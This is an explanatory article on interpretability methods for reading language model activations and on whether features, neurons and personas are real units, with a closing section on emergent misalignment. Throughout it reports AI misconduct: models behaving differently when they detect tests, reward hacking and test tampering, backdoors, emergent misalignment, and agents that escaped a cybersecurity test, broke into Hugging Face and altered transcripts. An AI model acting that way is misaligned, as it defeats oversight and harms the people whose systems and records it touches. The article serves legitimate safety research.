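The loss rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the description to be true or even in English, so the two parts could learn a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

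To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text snippets. They also add a penalty that discourages drift in the verbalizer's writing. But the summaries reintroduce some of the analyst's choices. The researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet and to list the four or five most important features. The NLA's descriptions keep the style of these summaries throughout training, and the researchers acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases.

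The descriptions also contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved, probably because a wrong detail can still help the reconstructor. Naming the wrong chronicle, for example, still conveys that the subject is Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the subject hurt it more than removing unrelated ones.

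The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

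They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of the first line referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and even that might be because steering with a description that contains "mouse" simply makes the word more likely.

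A second experiment avoids that problem. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd numbers more common, although neither word names a number. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the model's choice. But the model's behavior on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

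Other methods supported some of the descriptions. In one test, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the question.

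Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect whether Claude Opus 4.6 thinks it is being tested. An LLM judge looked for signs of this belief in the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript. It found them in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test. It also found them in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

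This supports comparisons between conditions, but not the absolute figures. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens tended to miss the short passage where the model stated it.

NLAs have helped AI agents find a model's hidden objective, but there may be things they can't describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that sets off unusual behavior, may be unable to describe its own trigger, even though other methods can detect it. An NLA also describes an activation at one layer, not how the network computed it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant that would describe the change between two layers instead.

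### Asking the activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher can ask it "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" instead of relying on a general description that might not mention this.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about the subject from those activations alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Karvonen and colleagues with the name and with showing that first training oracles to reconstruct text from activations improves them. Relying on known answers is a weakness because interesting questions often have none, so an oracle has to generalize from easier questions.

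The question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess "yes" from the question alone, so an NLA that mentions Russian without being asked gives stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle confidently explained a model's answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. The researchers used only one narrow set of training questions, so better training might reduce both problems.

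An oracle's answers are easier to count than an NLA's descriptions because the oracle answers the same question about every activation. But someone has to choose that question, just as someone had to name each behavior for an LLM judge.

### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, immediately or later. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026. It builds on the logit lens, which reads the likely next tokens from an activation in the middle of the network as though it came from the final layer. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where the network represents information differently than in the final layer.

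The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference by measuring what happens to an activation on its way through the network. If one number in the activation rises slightly, the final layer's activations change at that token and at every later one. A table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

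To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token. For example, suppose h is (1, 2) and the rows of J are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). Then J × h = (2.5, 1). If we skip the rescaling and the model scores "bug" by the first number and "loop" by the second, "bug" gets 2.5 and "loop" gets 1, so the readout lists "bug" first.

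Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its use in a single prompt. For example, an activation representing France might mainly raise the score of "Paris" in a question about capitals, and might raise the score of "butter" in a recipe. These uses should mostly average out, leaving a disposition to talk about France.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could bring out malicious behavior that was otherwise absent, so the representations apparently affected what the model did.

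The lens still has a fixed vocabulary, with one entry for every token. Its advantage over a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is that the tokens exist before anyone studies the model and have readable names. But the basic version has no entry for an idea that takes several tokens to express. Readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next word.

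Coverage is a bigger problem. The researchers call the part of the activations made up of a few of these word directions the J-space. They argue that it works like a shared workspace that many of the network's circuits read from and write to. Its capacity is limited, and most of the model's features lie outside it. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. A list of words from the lens might therefore explain a deliberate plan to edit a test but miss an automatic habit of doing so. The boundary of the J-space also depends partly on the analyst, who chooses how many word directions may combine at once, and the researchers call that number somewhat arbitrary.

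Later versions read activations more reliably. The R-lens calculates the rates of change differently, mainly to improve readouts in early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which uses the same calculation and also sorts activations into clusters, each with its own Jacobian. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was better than either earlier lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

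### Letting the purpose choose

The second approach starts from a problem and uses whatever unit helps to solve it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and give objective feedback. Success at a proxy task should convince the researchers that they have moved closer to the larger goal.

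*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple steering can work better than more complex methods. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing them. Researchers found a single direction for awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. They did this without an account of the model's other features.

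The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations using few active features. Nanda and colleagues now say they didn't know what those scores meant, since nobody could say how small the error needed to be. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built from a few dictionary features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

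They therefore recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if those fail. They still welcome exploratory research, as long as it has a time limit and a proxy task to validate the result.

For the coding agent, a suitable proxy task would be predicting which runs will tamper with a test. The engineer could try a behavior rate, a persona vector and a probe, and keep whichever predicted best. Another unit might work better for a different question, such as why a customer-service agent gives wrong refunds. The pragmatic approach doesn't require these answers to fit together into one explanation.

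Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and describing how they interact, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies what it calls model cognition at several levels of abstraction, so small components are no longer the default level.

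One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate, and understanding them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

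An investigation at OpenAI shows how little evidence investigators can have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model. They found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The investigators' 91-page report never uses the word "activation". Henry attributes this partly to the state of the tools, citing the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over many steps.

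### The case for complete reverse-engineering

Neither team says work on complete understanding should stop. Nanda and colleagues consider it far out of reach but accept that it might succeed with more time and investment. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda says more bluntly that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

A commenter under the DeepMind post objects to choosing research by its expected usefulness, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a rule favoring results within ten years might have steered them toward smaller problems. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers who think such improvements can reduce the risk should generally prefer them. Newton's example doesn't refute this reply, because it leaves out everyone who pursued a grand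 theory and failed. But it does illustrate a drawback of proxy tasks, which favor problems that people can already state clearly.

The limits of NLAs are a more specific reason to keep improving other methods. An NLA can't show which part of an activation led to its description, and it doesn't explain the algorithm the network is running. Researchers need another method to check whether a description is true, and in the 491 case they used an attribution graph built from dictionary features.

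### From readouts to a global account

An NLA description and a Jacobian lens readout both cover one activation at one layer. The lens has a global part, since J is a single average over many prompts, but J alone isn't enough to tell which words come up in which situations. Reading every description is also impractical. At 500 tokens per description, a conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider about that length the practical limit for an NLA.

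A global account therefore needs a rule for grouping the readouts, and the rule affects the result. In the study of test awareness, a transcript counted as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Suppose 1% of descriptions do, independently of one another. The share of transcripts that count as aware is then

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39.

With 200 descriptions per transcript, the figure would be 87%, even though the model had not changed. The researchers therefore call their rule arbitrary and use it only to compare conditions.

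Free text is also harder to compare than feature strengths. An analyst can subtract a feature's strength in one model from its strength in another, but paragraphs have no equivalent operation. "This is a safety evaluation context" and "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" share hardly any words, yet both suggest awareness of a test. An LLM judge can group them, but only after someone has told it what to look for. A program could cluster the descriptions without such instructions, but the clusters would then become the units, and their boundaries would depend on how the program measures similarity.

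What an NLA describes also depends on the layer it is trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a Claude model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used during its training, like the Llama model that favored chocolate in recipes. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned the scoring system's biases. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the scoring system. An analyst with only the second NLA would have found a collection of odd preferences without learning that they all served to exploit the scoring system.

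## Are the units in the model or chosen by the analyst?

The two readings of the chocolate-loving model suggest that the entries for any unit discussed so far might reflect how the analyst examined the model rather than what it contains.

Whether the units are in the model or chosen by the analyst matters most for claims that something is absent. Suppose an auditor finds that no feature for deception is active while a coding agent reports on its work. This is strong evidence that the report is honest if the model has one true set of features and the auditor has all of them, but very weak evidence if an equally good dictionary would have contained an active deception feature.

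### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it includes everything needed to explain the network) and atomic (its units don't divide into simpler ones). The chemical elements come close to this, since any two laboratories will end up with the same list. Some researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would find such a set for a language model.

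Leask and colleagues invented a procedure called stitching to test whether a dictionary is complete. They inserted a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt activations more accurately. If it did, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

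If the error rose instead, the smaller dictionary already contained the information, and the new feature added it a second time. For example, suppose an activation contains 2 units of a "bridges" direction, and the smaller dictionary reconstructs them correctly. A second bridges feature adds another 2, so the total is 4 and the squared error rises from 0 to 4. In such cases the researchers replaced the feature's counterparts in the smaller dictionary with the new feature, instead of adding it alongside them.

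Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they counted a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary were missing from the one with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

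The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. A canonical set could still exist, because a bigger dictionary might eventually include everything. It could also exist despite feature splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Such a split adds detail without contradicting the broader feature. But some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller ones. They seemed to be compounds, which a list of atomic units should not contain.

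### Why sparsity rewards compounds

Leask and colleagues explain compound features with an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and would describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, and would describe the same square with the single feature "blue square".

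The sparsity penalty favors the nine. Suppose the directions for blue and square are at right angles and a blue square has a strength of 1 along each.

| Dictionary | Active features | Sum of strengths | Penalty with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | blue (1), square (1) | 2 | 0.20 |
| Nine features | blue square (1.41) | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. Training a sparse autoencoder that allows a fixed number of active features also favors the compound, because it uses one active feature instead of two.

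Compounds need more entries, though. With ten colors and ten shapes, the simple dictionary needs 20 features and the compound one needs 100, so only a large dictionary can hold all the compounds. Making a dictionary larger can therefore move it further from atomic units. An analyst who finds no entry for "blue" in the nine-feature dictionary might also wrongly conclude that the network lacks a general concept of blue.

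To see whether real features were compounds, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the first one's GPT-2 dictionary. It had to rebuild each direction from about 4 of 2,304 simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

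This is good evidence that many features can be split, but weaker evidence that the network builds them from those parts. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some look more like associations than components. For example, the feature for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. A network might store Einstein as a single item whose direction lies near those of other scientists because it uses them in similar ways. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

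### The same data, different features

Uniqueness is easier to test, because one can train the same sparse autoencoder twice. Training starts from random numbers determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

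Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features, trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run was related to fragments of longer words. A sensible label is therefore not evidence that a second analyst would find the same feature.

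Overlap depends on the method. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Overlap was also higher for older sparse autoencoders, which use a penalty to limit active features instead of fixing their number. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for models of chemical structures and found relatively high overlap. In early layers, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a near-identical counterpart in a larger one, compared with 55% to 65% in other layers.

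The meaning of the disagreement depends on which features fail to reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to track superficial things, such as a particular string of letters.

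Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features differed individually from run to run but together covered much the same region of activation space. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane in a similar way. In that case the region is a property of the network, while the particular features found in it depend on the training run. An explanation could list the region as one entry, but the entry would be harder to name.

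There is a mathematical reason to expect several valid dictionaries. One with more directions than dimensions can often rebuild an activation in more than one way. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. If no activation uses more than m features, each activation has only one description as long as

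spark > 2m.

Three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3, so descriptions with one active feature are unique but descriptions with two may not be. The condition also applies to a dictionary that is already known, and finding the right dictionary is harder.

Part of the disagreement may come from the sparse autoencoder's encoder, which computes every feature's strength in a single step. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the feature strengths of each activation. This made dictionaries more consistent across seeds for several language and vision models, so the networks don't cause all of the disagreement.

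*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, but agreement isn't enough to show that the runs have found them. If the penalty favors compounds such as "blue square", every run may produce the same nine compounds and miss the six simpler features.

### Good scores from random parts

Another way to look for artifacts is to run a method where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance positives.

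In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built similar controls by training sparse autoencoders in which part of the dictionary stayed random. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these baselines came close to fully trained dictionaries.

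| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against the dictionaries. The third baseline is also only partly random, and its directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is a large similarity in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, anyone who cites a good label score as proof that a feature is real now has to explain why a partly random dictionary scores almost as well.

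Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43% of the features. All four found mainly the most common features.

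### A stricter standard for dictionaries

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers have been adding tests without saying what a good dictionary is for. They propose that a dictionary should supply "atomic interpretable units" that an analyst can credit for an output. From this they derive five requirements: each feature stands for one concept, no two features duplicate each other, every concept has a feature, no feature goes unused, and only a few features are active at once.

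Zhang and Wang's main finding is that, across hundreds of sparse autoencoders, the features with the largest share of the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Most evaluations obscure this because they give every feature equal weight when averaging interpretability scores, although a few features account for much of the activation. Suppose 99 features each score 0.9 and one scores 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.89. If the low-scoring feature accounts for 30% of the total activation, the average weighted by activation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72.

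The proposal also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on the analyst's choices. A dictionary counts as complete if it covers the concepts "we want to explain", at a level of detail that somebody has to specify. The same dictionary could pass with one set of concepts and fail with another.

Few of these critics want to abandon dictionaries. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. In June 2026, Anthropic still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and was extending them to whole turns of a conversation. This position is reasonable for discovery, because researchers can test a concept without relying on the feature that suggested it. But it doesn't help the auditor who found no active deception feature, because a dictionary trained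 with a different seed might have produced one.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are already part of a network, so an analyst doesn't have to train them separately. In each layer of a language model, a block of neurons takes the current activation as input. Each neuron computes a single number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation that later layers receive. Researchers mostly stopped using neurons as units because many neurons respond to unrelated things, which superposition seemed to explain.

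In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence, which came largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to network design, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car, instead of mixing unrelated things as superposition would lead one to expect.

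For language models, the essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up new jobs during training that extend its earlier ones. One neuron started with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", the combination would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the end result.

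Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They tested three ways in which neurons could have failed as units.

The model predicts text nearly as well when only a small share of its expert neurons are active at once. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the network, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This makes it less likely that only large groups of neurons have identifiable roles.

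Another possibility is that a neuron had too many roles for a short description to cover. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This method can count two unlike inputs as one role if the network uses them in the same way.

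Finally, the researchers tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to predict a neuron's activity. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

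*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, interprets neurons by what they contribute to the model's output rather than by what activates them. It uses the Jacobian lens to turn these contributions into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the probability of "John" (the tool is named John the Ripper), even though its inputs concerned two unrelated subjects.

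In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times without adding to this figure. The lens also represents contributions as words, so it might miss a second contribution that no word expresses.

Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to using neurons as units. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, contrary to critics' claim that the way a network represents a concept changes from layer to layer. Critics had also objected that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

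### How clean are the neurons?

All of Goodfire's figures for how few neurons matter came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the models grew faster than the share fell. A reader couldn't use a description of one token that mentions 286,000 neurons, even if each neuron were clear.

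The group also suspects that the router partly explains why the neurons look clean. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond specifically to legal text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, whose routing depends much less on which token it is handling.

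The loss itself may be a poor guide. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* warns that destroying 95% of a large model's circuits could change its output very little, because the remaining 5% might be enough for the most common predictions. If so, the 92.2% of activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could include whatever handles rare situations. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) similarly argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that descriptions should hold on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

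By contrast, an earlier paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that for AlexNet, another image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could reply that old network designs produce messy neurons. That is plausible for InceptionV1, where retraining supports it, but someone would have to retrain AlexNet to test it there.

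Cammarata also concedes that the 90% depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. An analyst can call this one job or several, and Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the choice.

Neurons therefore meet one of the three conditions for canonical units by construction, because everyone who examines the model finds the same neurons, whatever seed they use. Units can meet this condition and still be poor for explanation. Everyone finds the same pixels in a photograph, for example, but pixels are a poor way to explain what it shows. A list of neurons is also incomplete, since attention heads do much of the model's computation. Some neurons aren't atomic either, as Tigges and colleagues accept that some have several unrelated roles.

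If the neuron results hold up, dictionaries would lose their main justification, that neurons are too tangled to read. They could still be useful as summaries. A feature that stands for the joint effect of 500 neurons is easier to work with than the neurons themselves, and researchers could check it against them. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) suggests that the better choice depends on the task. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

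### Behaviors, goals and personas

Analysts define behaviors such as "delusional sycophancy", with a cutoff of 7 out of 10, rather than finding them in the network. How often a model shows a behavior is still a fact about the model, just as the number of patients with high blood pressure is a fact about the patients even though doctors set the threshold. The risk of an artifact comes from the measurement, for example when the rate changes because a different model plays the user. Deriving the list of behaviors from data, as in the factor analysis of agents' behavior, reduces the analyst's role but doesn't remove it.

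Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so the analyst partly chooses how to describe a goal. But the description is more than a choice of words if behavior in a new situation could show that it is wrong.

Personas are a mixed case. Developers name the Assistant and train the model to enact it, so this unit exists before any outside analyst studies the model, much like the label "zebra". Developers don't define other characters in this way. The main component of persona space is similar in three models, which is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to one network, but the same researchers chose the roles for all three.

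### Ruling out an artifact

No single result would show whether every unit is in the model, but some results would be strong evidence that a particular unit is. One is that the method no longer finds the unit when there is nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives. For a feature, one alternative is that a randomly initialized network would yield an equally convincing feature. For a behavior, an alternative might be that the judge gives similar scores to conversations in which the behavior can't occur.

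A different method should also find the unit. Rerunning the same method with a new seed is a weaker test because both runs share a bias toward compounds. If a sparse autoencoder, a probe built from labeled examples and a group of neurons all picked out the same direction, no single method's bias could easily explain the agreement.

The strongest evidence would come from an intervention whose result depends on where the unit's boundaries lie. For the Einstein feature, researchers could subtract only its "Germany" part from the model's activations and ask about Einstein. If the model no longer gives his birthplace correctly but still identifies him as a physicist, the network represents the two facts separately. If all its answers about him get equally worse, the division exists only in the second dictionary. The engineer could also subtract a direction for gaming tests, then give the agent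 both the locked test file and an ordinary repair. If the direction is a real unit, subtracting it should change what the agent does about the test and leave its programming skill intact, while an equally large push in a random direction should not have this effect.

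## Emergent misalignment explained with each unit

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of bad answer. Researchers have explained it with behaviors, personas, features and differences between models, so it is a good test of whether these units reduce to one another, for example whether a persona is just a few features.

Jan Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the problem. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026)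 reports that 20% of the original model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% over a wider set of 48.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although the model had learned to write nearly the same code.

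Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

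### A rate that rises outside the training task

A behavioral explanation describes emergent misalignment as a rise in the rate of harmful answers on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers usually have an LLM score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

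The rate depends on these choices. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cutoffs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, such as examples expressing a taste for unpopular art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of about 5% may therefore mean only that unusual training has weakened a model's safeguards.

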